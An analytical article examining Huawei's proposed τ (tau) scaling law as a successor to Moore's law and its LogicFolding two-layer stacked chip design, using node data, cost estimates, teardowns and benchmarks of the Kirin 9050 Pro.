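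The speech drew far more attention than conference papers usually do. He Tingbo had been out of public view since 2019 (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei's 'chip queen' help China beat the US tech blockade?*). After her announcement, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, rose more than 18% (Fortune, 2026, *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC*).

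She argues that making transistors smaller is no longer worthwhile. In her view, shrinking them was a way to shorten users' waits, because smaller transistors switched faster and signals had less far to travel. She says engineers should therefore measure delay, which she writes as the Greek letter τ (tau), and cut it wherever it occurs, from a single transistor to a whole data centre. She calls this τ scaling and proposes it as the successor to Moore's law.

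### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law described what the industry was doing, not a law of physics, and companies then kept it true by planning for it.

The physics came from Robert Dennard of IBM, in 1974. Suppose a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor K and lowers its voltage V by the same factor. The electric field inside stays as it was. The current I falls to 1/K, and so does the capacitance C, which is the charge the transistor takes up per volt. The time it needs to switch is

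delay = V × C / I

and this also falls to 1/K, the figure that *DeepScaleTool* (2021) lists among the traditional scaling factors. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/K² as much. It also takes up 1/K² of the area, which means that a square millimetre packed with the smaller transistors gives off no more heat than before. With K at 1.4, roughly one generation, a chip could hold twice as many transistors and run them 40% faster without getting hotter.

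This stopped around 2005, because voltages stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volt cut from the threshold voltage at which it turns on. Once leakage made up a serious share of power use, designers could not lower the threshold much further. They could not lower the supply voltage much either, because transistors become slow when it is too close to the threshold. If the voltage stays constant while the transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4 and clock speed rises by the same factor, heat per square millimetre doubles in each generation.

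The break shows in the clock speeds of desktop processors, which rose from about 0.1 gigahertz in 1994 to 3.8 in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest reached only about 6. Chipmakers used their extra transistors for more processor cores, and kept part of each chip switched off at any moment to prevent overheating (engineers call this dark silicon). He Tingbo's account of this is the standard one.

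### Slow wires

Her next point is about the wires between transistors, and it matters more for what Huawei went on to build. The resistance of a wire, as Li sets out in *Electrical Characteristics of CMOS*, depends on its material and shape:

R = ρ × L / (W × t)

Here ρ is the resistivity of the metal, and L, W and t are the wire's length, width and thickness. The wire's capacitance, C, also grows with its length. A signal's delay along the wire is proportional to R × C, so the delay grows with the square of the length.

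When a small circuit shrinks by a factor of K, its wires get shorter, but their cross-section falls by K², so each wire's resistance rises by K while its capacitance falls by K. The wire's delay depends on the product of the two, so it stays the same even though the transistors get faster. A wire that still has to cross the whole die gets thinner but no shorter, so its delay grows by a factor of K², or about double in one generation. Designers break up long wires with small amplifiers called repeaters, which make the delay grow in proportion to length instead of its square, but the repeaters use power. Copper also conducts less well in the finest wires, because electrons scatter off the sides.

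He Tingbo writes that the resistance and capacitance of local wiring now cause several times as much delay as the electrons' trip through the transistor. Shortening the transistor also speeds up that trip less than it once did. Halving the distance used to cut the time to a quarter, but in very short transistors electrons reach a top speed, so halving the distance only halves the time.

Rearranging a circuit to shorten its wires can therefore save time that a smaller transistor would not. That part of her case is strong and applies to any chipmaker at any process node.

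### What new nodes still deliver

Shrinking transistors still improves chips, according to the foundries' own figures, which compare each new node with an older one. In each row of the table below, designers can take the extra speed, the lower power, or some of each.

| Step | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 to N5 | 1.8 times (logic only) | +15% | −30% | 2020 |
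| TSMC N5 to N3E | 1.6 times (logic only) | +18% | About −33% | 2023 |
| TSMC N3E to N2 | 1.15 times (whole chip) | +10–15% | −25–30% | Late 2025 |
| TSMC N2P to A16 | 1.07–1.10 times (whole chip) | +8–10% | −15–20% | Second half of 2026, planned |
| TSMC N2 to A14 | About 1.2 times | +10–15% | −25–30% | 2028, planned |
| Intel 3 to 18A | Up to 1.3 times | Up to 15% more performance per watt | | 2025 |
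| Intel 18A to 14A | About 1.3 times | 15–20% more performance per watt | | Planned |
| Samsung SF3 to SF2 | 5% less area | +12%, as first announced | 25% better efficiency, as first announced | 2025 |

Gains in transistor density have shrunk a lot. Part of the drop comes from TSMC now reporting density for a whole chip, which includes memory cells and analog circuits that hardly shrink. But by that same measure, N3E was about 1.3 times as dense as N5, and no later step on TSMC's list matches that gain. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown for SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) note that the memory cells on TSMC's latest nodes have shrunk little or not at all.

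By contrast, each full generation still cuts power use by between a quarter and a third, much as it did in 2020. Compounded across TSMC's generations, these savings mean a circuit on N2 needs about a third of the power it needed on N7 to run at the same speed. Huawei gives up roughly that saving by staying on 7-nanometre-class nodes.

Measurements of finished chips point the same way. Ahmad and Wagner compared processor cores in Huawei's 2025 phone chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, with Apple's. Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts. Even Apple's M1 from 2020, made on TSMC's 5-nanometre node, was 57% faster than the Huawei core at a similar power. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both the older node and Huawei's less advanced core designs, but without the same core built on both nodes, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

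CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, went much further than He Tingbo by saying that chips become unstable below 3 nanometres. The "3" is only a label, and Intel already sells processors on 18A, whose name stands for 1.8 nanometres.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is also still shrinking its transistors. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the area of the Kirin's middle-sized cores shrank by about 22% between SMIC's last two nodes, mostly because of the new process. They describe two further nodes that SMIC could reach without EUV machines, each harder and more expensive than the one before. The claim in He Tingbo's paper that the geometric roadmap "plateaued" six years ago is therefore too strong even for Huawei, although the steps since then have been small and expensive.

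### What a transistor costs

According to DeepTech's summary, Liao made the narrower claim that only the economic benefit of shrinking transistors had disappeared by the 16- and 7-nanometre generations. He Tingbo says much the same about cost, and adds that designing a single 2-nanometre chip now costs more than a billion dollars.

In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled what a leading foundry charges for a finished wafer. As a rough check, the last column divides their estimated prices by the number of transistors that fit on a wafer at TSMC's peak densities.

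| Node | Price per wafer | Rise from the node before | Transistors per mm² | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | $3,984 | +8% | 29 million | $1.95 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | +50% | 53 million | $1.61 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | +56% | 91 million | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | +82% | 138–164 million | $1.47–1.74 |

(The range for 5 nanometres reflects two ways of counting density. The node was also brand new in 2020, and wafer prices usually come down as a process matures.)

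The price of a transistor fell by about a quarter over the two generations from 16 to 7 nanometres, then stopped falling. Under the old pattern, it would have roughly halved over those two generations. More recent press reports put a 3-nanometre wafer at around $20,000 and a 2-nanometre one at $30,000. The 2-nanometre wafer holds only 15% more transistors, so at those prices each transistor costs about 30% more.

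The TechInsights analyst Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law broken?*, recalls Moore saying in the 1990s that his law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. Assuming he meant from one generation to the next, the increase was within that limit at 16 nanometres and has exceeded it at every node in the table since, which fits Liao's date very well. Others would date the failure earlier. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures in 2023 in which the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre node of about 2012.

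This matters less for AI chips, though. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100. At $30,000 a wafer, the silicon costs $500 per die before losses to defects, and the finished product sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A billion-dollar design budget spread over five million processors adds $200 to each. Nvidia's customers also gain when a new node cuts power by a quarter, because they can fit more computing into a data centre with a fixed electricity supply. The economic argument applies mainly to companies such as makers of cheap phones, which don't have customers like these.

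It might also apply to companies that can choose their node freely. CGTN (2026) quotes Xu Zhijun, the Huawei chairman, as saying that anyone who follows the new method can make chips "based on 7nm technology at lower cost". He could be right about a foundry with TSMC's costs, based on the estimates above. A billion 7-nanometre transistors are up to $0.29 cheaper than a billion at 5 nanometres, so a two-layer 7-nanometre stack would be cheaper if the stacking cost less than that difference. But SMIC's latest process matches the density of TSMC's N6 without matching its cost, according to Ahmad and Wagner, because it needs many more patterning steps.

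### Whether shrinking was really about time

The middle step of He Tingbo's argument has the least evidence behind it. She writes that Moore's law was "never fundamentally about geometry" and that spatial scaling was only a way to compress time.

Geometry was indeed a means, but to several ends, and Moore himself cared about a different one. His 1965 observation concerned the number of components per chip at which each one costs least, and Hutcheson adds that in later years Moore thought density per area and cost were the more important parts of his law. Memory chips are also a problem for her argument. Over several decades, shrinking raised a memory chip's capacity many thousandfold but made fetching data from it only a few times faster. People still bought the chips because they wanted the capacity.

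In the twenty years after 2005, transistor counts kept doubling while clock speeds barely moved. Computers became far more capable because they did more things in parallel. He Tingbo can fairly reply that a job spread over more cores finishes sooner, so this was also time compression. But by that definition, almost any improvement in a computer counts as time compression, and saying that shrinking was about time comes close to saying it was about performance.

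### Tau from transistor to data centre

In electronics, τ is the time constant of a circuit, the time a capacitor takes to reach 63% of its final voltage when charged through a resistor. It equals the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, or R × C. A resistance of a thousand ohms and a capacitance of one femtofarad (a millionth of a billionth of a farad) give a time constant of one picosecond, or a trillionth of a second. These are plausible values for a short wire and the transistor it drives.

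He Tingbo extends the idea to four layers, which together span about twelve orders of magnitude in time:

| Layer | What τ measures | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor | The time to switch | Materials in which electrons move faster, better control of the channel, less resistance and capacitance in the nearest wiring |
| Circuit | The time a signal takes along its path | Better metals and insulators, and above all shorter wires |
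| Chip | The time for a calculation or a trip to memory | Processor design, caches, networks on the chip |
| System | The time to send a message between chips or keep them in step | Faster links, simpler protocols, a better network layout |

She writes the whole as

τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

and explains that each layer's τ contains the delays of the layers beneath it plus whatever overhead the layer adds. She doesn't give the function f. It could hardly have one fixed form, since a program that fetches data while it calculates hides one delay behind another, and a program that has to wait adds them up.

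Only the lower two layers involve time constants in the textbook sense. Higher up, τ means latency, the wait between a request and its answer. According to He Tingbo, τ governs latency, frequency, bandwidth and throughput, so engineers at every layer can discuss the same quantity in the same units. This isn't quite right for throughput, which also depends on how many users a system serves at once. Suppose one AI system serves 1,000 users at once and gives each a new word fragment every 20 milliseconds, while another serves ten users and gives each a fragment every 5 milliseconds. The second has a quarter of the delay, but the first produces 50,000 fragments a second against the second's 2,000 and earns its owner far more money.

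### The yearly factors

The paper also contains a rule for progress from one generation to the next:

τ(next) = τ(now) / α

In the May version, He Tingbo put α at about 1.3 per year for phones and similar devices with little power to spare, about 1.5 for self-driving systems that must react in time to be safe, and up to 10 for AI. She wrote that "production experience to date" indicated these values. In July she instead presented them as what Huawei expects over the next ten years, according to ZeR0, and applied the factor of 10 specifically to generating AI output.

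The change was wise, because the May version contained evidence against its own claim. In its table of Kirin phone chips, the clock speed of the fastest core rises from 2.6 gigahertz in 2023 to 2.65 in 2024 and 2.75 in 2025, or about 3% a year. The planned rise to 4 gigahertz by 2029 is faster, but still only 10% a year.

Clock speed may be the wrong measure, but the paper doesn't specify which one to use. For the 2026 phone chip, Huawei's measurements give a factor below 1.3 by clock speed (about 1.13) or a processor benchmark (about 1.18), but a higher one by graphics frames (about 1.42) or peak AI calculations (about 2.41).

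The AI factor is the strangest, because a tenfold gain every year for ten years would compound to ten billion. He Tingbo forecasts that the integration of AI hardware will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2035, or about 1.7 times a year. Nearly all of a sustained tenfold gain would therefore have to come from more chips per system, better software, or models that need less computing. One exceptional year would satisfy the words "up to", but the claim is not credible as a forecast for a decade.

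The July revision corrected other imprecise statements. According to ZeR0, it added the test conditions for the gain in clock speed (room temperature, 1.1 volts) and changed the best-known result from "41% better power efficiency" to 41% less power at equal performance. The corrected claim is larger, because a chip that does the same work on 59% of the power does 69% more work per watt. The old wording remains in the revised paper's summary box.

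### Law, target or method

Moore's law began as an observation and became a target. Dennard's rules were predictions from physics that anybody could test by choosing K, calculating the delay and heat, and building the transistor. He Tingbo's rule looks like Dennard's, but it predicts nothing until somebody specifies which delay τ stands for and what α should be. If each use has its own α, a poor year just means a smaller α, so the rule shouldn't be called a law in that form because no result could refute it.

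Huawei's leaders also disagree about the status of τ scaling. In the paper, it is the successor to Moore's law. Six days later, CGTN reported Xu Zhijun's view that it is not meant to replace Moore's law and is a method Huawei developed and tested in practice.

Xu's description of τ scaling as a method is the better one. Engineers who use it look for the longest delay and work on shortening it. Suppose a task takes 100 milliseconds, of which a processor spends 60 waiting for other chips, 30 waiting for memory and 10 calculating. Doubling the speed of the transistors that calculate saves 5 milliseconds, while halving the wait for other chips saves 30 and needs no new lithography machine. He Tingbo's similar rule for stacking circuits is that each added layer must remove more delay by shortening wires than its vertical connections add. Rules like these are useful because they can be shown to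 be wrong in a particular case.

She also proposes a way to make the method measurable. Most current benchmarks summarize a computer's performance on a task as one number. She wants a profile of the main delay at every layer and how much it could still be reduced. If Huawei and its competitors published these profiles for several generations of chips, outsiders could see whether the delays were really falling and where.

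Huawei is targeting clock speeds of 3.39 gigahertz in 2027, 3.71 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, and in May it had working silicon only for the first. Missing these targets would show that Huawei had overestimated its method, but meeting them would not show that the method can replace smaller transistors. To find that out, independent testers would have to compare Huawei's phone chips with competitors' at equal power over several years. If the performance gap narrows, reducing delay has made up for Huawei's older node. If it stays the same or widens, τ scaling is still a good method for every chipmaker to use, but those with better transistors will stay ahead.

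### What delay leaves out

He Tingbo concedes in the paper that τ is "a time law, not a joule law". Her example is a large AI computer that runs ten times faster and draws ten times the power, which is consistent with τ scaling but which no grid could supply. Each task would use the same energy as before, because the computer would draw ten times the power for a tenth of the time, but its owner would need an electricity connection with ten times the capacity.

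This gap is bigger than she makes it sound. In Dennard's scheme, the changes that made transistors faster automatically saved energy too. If delay is the only measure, an engineer can appear to make progress by raising the voltage. The energy of each switch grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 1.1 volts uses about 50% more energy. If the circuit then runs 20% faster, τ has improved but the chip is worse for nearly every buyer. Chip designers have long used a measure that accounts for both, the energy of an operation multiplied by its delay, which rises by about a quarter in this example.

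Huawei omitted the concession from its publicity. In its announcement, as carried in Silicon Semiconductor's *HUAWEI presents the Tau (τ) Scaling Law*, the company promised that a shorter τ would increase energy efficiency at every level, along with performance and density.

If shorter wires make a circuit faster than it needs to be, designers can save power by lowering its voltage until it runs at the old speed again. Huawei did this in its 2026 phone chip, whose fastest core matches its predecessor's speed at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. The voltage change alone cuts the energy of each switch by a third. He Tingbo repeated in September, in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), that the phone chip ran cool because her engineers chose to use the time savings to lower the voltage.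 AI companies that compete on speed may choose to keep the extra speed instead.

### The critics and Huawei's reply

Most outside experts had few objections to the physics but said the ideas were not new. Hutcheson (2026) wrote in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding", and that ideas for stacking logic had been around for five decades with little success because of cost and heat. Ahmad and Wagner consider τ scaling to be what the rest of the industry calls system-technology co-optimization, in which engineers design the circuits, the package and the whole computer together instead of one after another. Digital Citizen's *Huawei’s Tau scaling claim faces skepticism* reports that the analyst Ian Cutress objected to the comparison with Moore's law.

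Three days after the speech, Jensen Huang called the method a breakthrough but no threat, and said TSMC had had the technology for ten years, according to CGTN. Ten years is about right for TSMC's advanced packaging in general, but too long for its technique for bonding dies directly on top of each other, which is the closest equivalent to Huawei's method. TSMC proposed that technique in 2018 and began mass production in 2022, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). Intel also tried a stacked processor, Lakefield, but it went into just two consumer products before heat and cost drove it off the market, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

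A few analysts saw value in the way Huawei had combined old ideas. Kitty Fok of the research firm IDC told Bloomberg, in the report that Fortune carried, that τ scaling summed up existing trends but seemed to be the first attempt by a company to turn them into a coherent theory. Futurum Group's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* went further and called it the "most theoretically coherent post-Moore framing yet". The theory is less coherent than they suggest, because its central function is unspecified, but it could still help a company the size of Huawei, whose teams work on all four layers, by giving circuit designers and network engineers a common goal.

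In September He Tingbo responded to critics who look inside a τ chip, find the same transistors as before and conclude that nothing has changed. She compared this to treating the integrated circuit as an afterthought to the transistor, when how engineers connected transistors mattered as much as the transistors themselves. She also rejected the word "packaging", because packaging plants place finished dies with an accuracy of around a micrometre, whereas Huawei bonds whole wafers with the far more precise alignment of a chip factory and spreads a single circuit over both layers. Ahmad and Wagner accept that last distinction, since existing AMD products stack memory or communication circuits with a processor, while Huawei splits the processor's own logic.

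The reply answers Hutcheson's criticism better than Huang's. Huawei may well have done something new with stacked circuits, but τ scaling doesn't depend on old transistors. TSMC's customers can also shorten their wires, on nodes that use a third of the power.

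## Stacking logic in two layers: how LogicFolding works and what the first chip shows

LogicFolding is Huawei's method of shortening wires. Its engineers split a single circuit block, such as a processor core, across two dies and bond the dies face to face. A signal that used to run across the block can then travel a few micrometres to the other die instead. In September 2026 Huawei launched the first chip built this way, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which He Tingbo's papers call the Kirin 2026. Liao expected outside firms to take this phone chip apart.

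### How folding speeds up a circuit

A processor keeps its working bits in registers, with logic gates between them. At each tick of the clock, the registers release their bits into the gates, and the results have to reach the next registers before the next tick. The slowest of these routes, called the critical path, limits the clock:

clock period ≥ register delay + gate delay + wire delay + clock skew

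Clock skew is the difference between the times at which the same tick reaches different registers.

The fastest core of the previous chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, ran at 2.75 gigahertz, which leaves 364 picoseconds between clock ticks. The new chip runs at 3.1 gigahertz, which leaves 323. Huawei therefore had to cut 41 picoseconds from the slowest paths. Its transistors were much the same as before, so most of the savings had to come from reducing wire delay and clock skew.

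Simple geometry gives an estimate of how much folding might shorten wires. If designers cut a square block with sides of length N into two equal areas and stack them, each layer can be a square with sides of N/√2, which is 29% shorter. Wires that cross the block shrink by about as much. ZeR0's translation of the July paper gives a reduction of about 30% in one representative core, close to this estimate. In September He Tingbo reported 20% for typical cores and up to 70% on some critical paths, presumably those whose two ends ended up almost directly above each other.

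Folding also improves how the clock signal is distributed. The signal reaches the registers through a branching network of wires and amplifiers, called buffers, that switch at every tick and use a lot of power. In one block, folding shortened this network by 28% and cut the number of buffers from 43,600 to 19,000. In the representative core, clock skew fell by a quarter, which leaves more of each clock period for calculation.

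On-chip memory (SRAM) is a grid of cells that the processor reads through long wires along the rows and columns. Shorter wires let Huawei run its SRAM more than 40% faster.

### How close together the bonds must be

To join the layers, a factory aligns two finished wafers, presses them together and slowly heats them. The oxide surfaces bond to each other, while the copper pads set into them expand, meet and fuse. The distance from the centre of one pad to the centre of the next is the bond pitch. Huawei compares it with the spacing of the wires in the top metal layer, just beneath the pads:

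gear ratio = bond pitch / top metal pitch

In the Kirin 9050 Pro, the bond pitch is 1.5 micrometres and the top metal pitch is 720 nanometres, so the gear ratio is about 2.1. Huawei's engineers found that folding needs a ratio below about 3 and works best near 1, where every top wire can connect to its own pad.

This is because widely spaced pads require extra wiring. Suppose a circuit needs 1,000 connections to the other layer. At a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, the pads fit in a square 47 micrometres wide, but at 10 micrometres, which He Tingbo gives as typical of advanced commercial chips, they need a square 316 micrometres wide. Many signals would then have to travel more than 100 micrometres to reach a pad, and folding was supposed to remove wires of that length.

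A fold is therefore worth making only if

time saved on wires > number of crossings × delay per crossing

As an illustration, suppose the wires in a path add 120 picoseconds of delay. If folding shortens them by 30%, it saves 36 picoseconds. Two crossings between the layers, at 5 picoseconds each, reduce the gain to 26. If detours to distant pads lengthen each crossing to 20 picoseconds, the folded path is slower than the flat one. He Tingbo writes that there is no exact formula for the necessary density. Her team had to find it by trying out designs.

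gentic.news, relaying an analysis by SemiAnalysis, puts TSMC's bond pitch at 6 micrometres and Intel's at 9. In a given area, Huawei would therefore fit 16 times as many bonds as TSMC and 36 times as many as Intel. The same account has TSMC reaching 4.5 micrometres only for products of 2030. This may be the one step in making processors where Huawei and its suppliers are ahead. Makers of camera sensors and flash memory have bonded whole wafers for years, though, so Huawei did not have to invent the technique.

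Chipmakers could connect the layers even more finely by building the upper transistors directly on top of the lower ones. He Tingbo rejects this for now because the heat needed to make the upper layer would damage the transistors below.

### Earlier stacked chips

Engineers who divide a chip into chiplets, small dies that each do one job, usually cut where little data has to cross. They can then test each chiplet alone and reuse it in other products. LogicFolding cuts where a lot of data crosses, and neither half of a folded core is useful without the other.

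AMD's 3D V-Cache, which Caixin dates to 2021, is closer to Huawei's method because it also uses direct copper bonds. It adds a die of extra cache, the fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need again soon. But the processor already has a cache and works without the extra die, and AMD sells many of the same designs with and without it.

Intel's Lakefield, which heat and cost drove off the market by 2021, is a weaker precedent than Huawei's critics suggest. Intel stacked a die with the processor cores on another that mainly handled input and output, and joined them with solder bumps about 50 micrometres apart. That gives 400 connections per square millimetre, against roughly 444,000 at Huawei's spacing. Intel's design saved space in thin laptops but could not shorten the wires inside a core, so it provided almost none of the speed that Huawei is after. Lakefield's problems with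 heat and cost still apply to Huawei, although Intel went on to use its stacking technology widely in later products.

### The teardowns

As of early December 2026, neither SemiAnalysis nor TechInsights, the two firms Liao named, appears to have published a teardown of the chip. TechInsights' latest Kirin study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, covers the previous chip, as does the SemiAnalysis teardown by Ahmad and Wagner.

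Smaller groups were faster to examine the chip. Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware review channel, had a laboratory slice it open, then reconstructed its interior in 3D. Kurnal Insights, a semiconductor analysis group, published microscope photographs of both dies. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives each die's size as 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, or 120.65 square millimetres.

At a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, two faces of that size have room for about 54 million bonds. This is consistent with Huawei's official figure, which 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reports as more than 50 million, including more than 5 million that carry signals. The bonds must therefore cover nearly the whole die. Those that don't carry signals, about nine-tenths of the total, presumably deliver power, serve as spares or hold the wafers together.

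The two dies total 241 square millimetres of silicon, about 70% more than the single die of the Kirin 9030, which SemiAnalysis measured at about 140. Because they are stacked, their footprint is slightly smaller than that die's. Huawei's claim of 53.5% more transistors per square millimetre uses the area of the footprint rather than the total area of silicon.

#### Which factory processes

SMIC reportedly made the upper die on N+3, its newest process, and the lower die on the older N+2. The evidence is thin, because IT之家 traces the claim to a social media user who studied the photographs, and neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it. If the claim is right, Huawei got its gains without a new process, since TechInsights had already found N+3 in the previous chip. The July paper would also be slightly wrong to describe both generations as made on the same node, as the new chip's lower die would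 be on an older one.

Using the older process for the lower die makes sense if that die holds mostly memory, which gains little from newer nodes. Huawei could then keep its scarcer N+3 wafers for logic.

#### The 80,000 vertical connections

Geekerwan counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias, which are separate from the 50 million bonds. These vias are copper columns that carry power and outside signals between the chip and the substrate below it. They have to pass through the lower die to reach the upper one, and designers must keep transistors a short distance away from each column, so the lower die loses area that a flat chip would not. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the loss is about 8% of the lower die's usable area, or nearly 10 square millimetres.

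#### Folded blocks or a separate cache die

IT之家 describes one die for logic and another for SRAM and cache. That sounds like AMD's V-Cache, and Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, asks how much logic Huawei has stacked. (The licensing report in his headline is from Bloomberg.) But Bùi writes that every major block spans both dies.

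Both descriptions fit the same layout. The fastest core has most of its computing units on the upper die and its first- and second-level caches on the lower die, directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. The graphics processor, the AI processor and the modem follow the same pattern. So the lower die is mostly memory, but each block's memory lies under that block's logic instead of in a separate pool.

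AMD's V-Cache adds to the outermost level of cache, which a core checks only when the nearer levels don't have the data, so a few extra picoseconds there make little difference to speed. A core uses its first-level cache every few clock cycles, and the round trip often limits the clock speed. Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products, gave this path as his example of a critical path at a briefing covered in 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* Huawei has gone further than AMD by folding the chip there.

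Huawei's first chip does not go as far as the company's own definition of LogicFolding. In the July paper, LogicFolding means spreading the gates of a critical path over both layers, treating the boundary between them as one more layer of wiring. The published teardowns show mostly memory under logic, with little sign of arithmetic circuits split between the dies, so "stacked logic" is a generous name for most of this chip. He Tingbo calls the first version deliberately conservative, with folding only on selected critical paths.

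### How fast the chip is

Geekerwan also ran Geekbench 7, a standard test of processor speed. The scores below come from 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026), except those for Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, which are Notebookcheck's results for three phones.

| Chip | Launched | Single-core | Multi-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | 2025 | Not listed | 9,300–10,953 |
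| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| **Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro** | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

Huawei said the clock was about 13% faster, and the 14% rise in the single-core score supports that claim. The multi-core score rose by 20%. At the launch Huawei advertised much larger gains, 24% for single-core and 52% for multi-core performance, but TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) shows that Huawei was comparing the new phone with one that used the older Kirin 9020.

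The Kirin still has only 53% of the A19 Pro's single-core speed and 81% of its multi-core speed. 快科技 warns that the faster cores ran at reduced clock speeds because Geekbench 7 was not yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, and that Geekerwan tested a thin folding phone with limited cooling. It suggests the true performance is 10 to 15% higher. Even with 15% added, the Kirin's single-core speed would be well behind that of the A17 Pro from 2023.

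Apple also has a newer chip, the A20 Pro, introduced in September 2026, which runs at nearly 5 gigahertz, according to Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro storms Geekbench with near-5 GHz clocks*. Most published scores for the newest chips use Geekbench 6, and Notebookcheck cautions that its scale differs from that of version 7, so those scores don't belong in the table.

Liao forecast that the gap would close, which requires Huawei to improve faster than its competitors. Between the A17 Pro and the A19 Pro, Apple's single-core scores rose by an average of 12% a year and its multi-core scores by 14%. Huawei's first folded chip gained 14% on single-core and 20% on multi-core. If Apple kept to its usual pace in 2026, Huawei roughly held its position on single-core speed and caught up a little on multi-core speed.

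#### Bernstein's three years

The investment research firm Bernstein was more enthusiastic. It called the chip an underestimated breakthrough and estimated that Huawei was now about three years behind Apple, down from four, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). This estimate appears to be based on the Geekbench 6 multi-core test, in which the Kirin beat the three-year-old A17 Pro.

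Three years is a fair estimate of the gap in multi-core speed, but it understates the gap overall. The Kirin beats the A17 Pro partly because it has nine cores rather than six. Huawei measured the new core as 18% faster than the old one on its own benchmark. Even if that is right, Apple's M1 from 2020 would still be about a third faster than the new core on Ahmad and Wagner's figures, which makes the single-core gap more than six years.

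Even the state-run Global Times, in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026), quotes a Beijing academic who says Apple still leads in peak single-core performance. He sees Huawei's progress in multi-core performance and AI, and the benchmarks support the multi-core claim.

### Where the power saving comes from

Huawei's best result is in power consumption. He Tingbo reports that the fastest core matches its predecessor's performance with 41% less power. Geekerwan measured a reduction of more than 30% at the same clock speed. The two figures are consistent because the new core does slightly more work per clock cycle, so it can match the old one at a 9% lower clock speed, which saves further power. Geekerwan also found that the chip's multi-core efficiency nearly equals that of the Dimensity 9400, which is made on one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes. That is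 impressive for a company limited to DUV lithography.

He Tingbo explains the saving by comparing a chip to an office worker who spends more energy on the commute than at the desk. Charging the wires uses more energy than switching the transistors, she argues, so shorter wires save the most. Her own data allow a check. The power a circuit uses while working is

power = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches on each tick, C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. (This α has nothing to do with the yearly factor in τ scaling.) For the fastest core, the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 and the clock by 9%. Together these changes cut power by

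1 − (0.9 / 1.1)² × 0.91 = 39%

That is nearly all of the 41%. The direct saving from shorter wires, which would appear as a lower C, is only about 3%, unless extra transistors hid a larger one. Shorter wires mainly helped by saving time, which Huawei then used to lower the voltage. But they weren't the only source of that time. The July paper mentions a way of adjusting clock skew after manufacture that alone added more than 5% to performance, and a flat chip could use something similar.

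The AI processor, or NPU, is a different case. When the new NPU runs at its predecessor's speed of 29 trillion operations per second, its clock is 63% lower and its voltage falls from 0.85 to 0.55. Those two changes should cut power by 84%, but the reported cut is 66%, so α × C, the rest of the formula, must have more than doubled. The old NPU had one large core and two small ones, and the new one has four large cores. Huawei saved power by running more hardware more slowly. Any chipmaker willing to pay for the silicon can do that on a flat die, although folding lets Huawei fit the extra cores into a phone.

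For graphics, He Tingbo reports 58% less power on the hardest frame of one game, while Huawei gave a figure of 45% at the October briefing. The November announcement again called the processor's 41% an efficiency gain.

The 41% saving looks less impressive next to Apple's low-power core, which outperformed the previous Kirin's best core while using 1 watt. The Kirin core used 4.5 watts, and a 41% cut would still leave it at about 2.7 watts.

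### Heat

Stacking concentrates heat because two layers share one footprint. He Tingbo's September paper, written mainly to answer this objection, gives the change in power per square millimetre of footprint for each block. All the figures are for the same work as before:

| Block | Power | Power per mm² of footprint |
|---|---|---|
| NPU | −66% | −73% |
| Fastest processor core | −41% | −5.6% |
| Signal processor | −25% | +24% |

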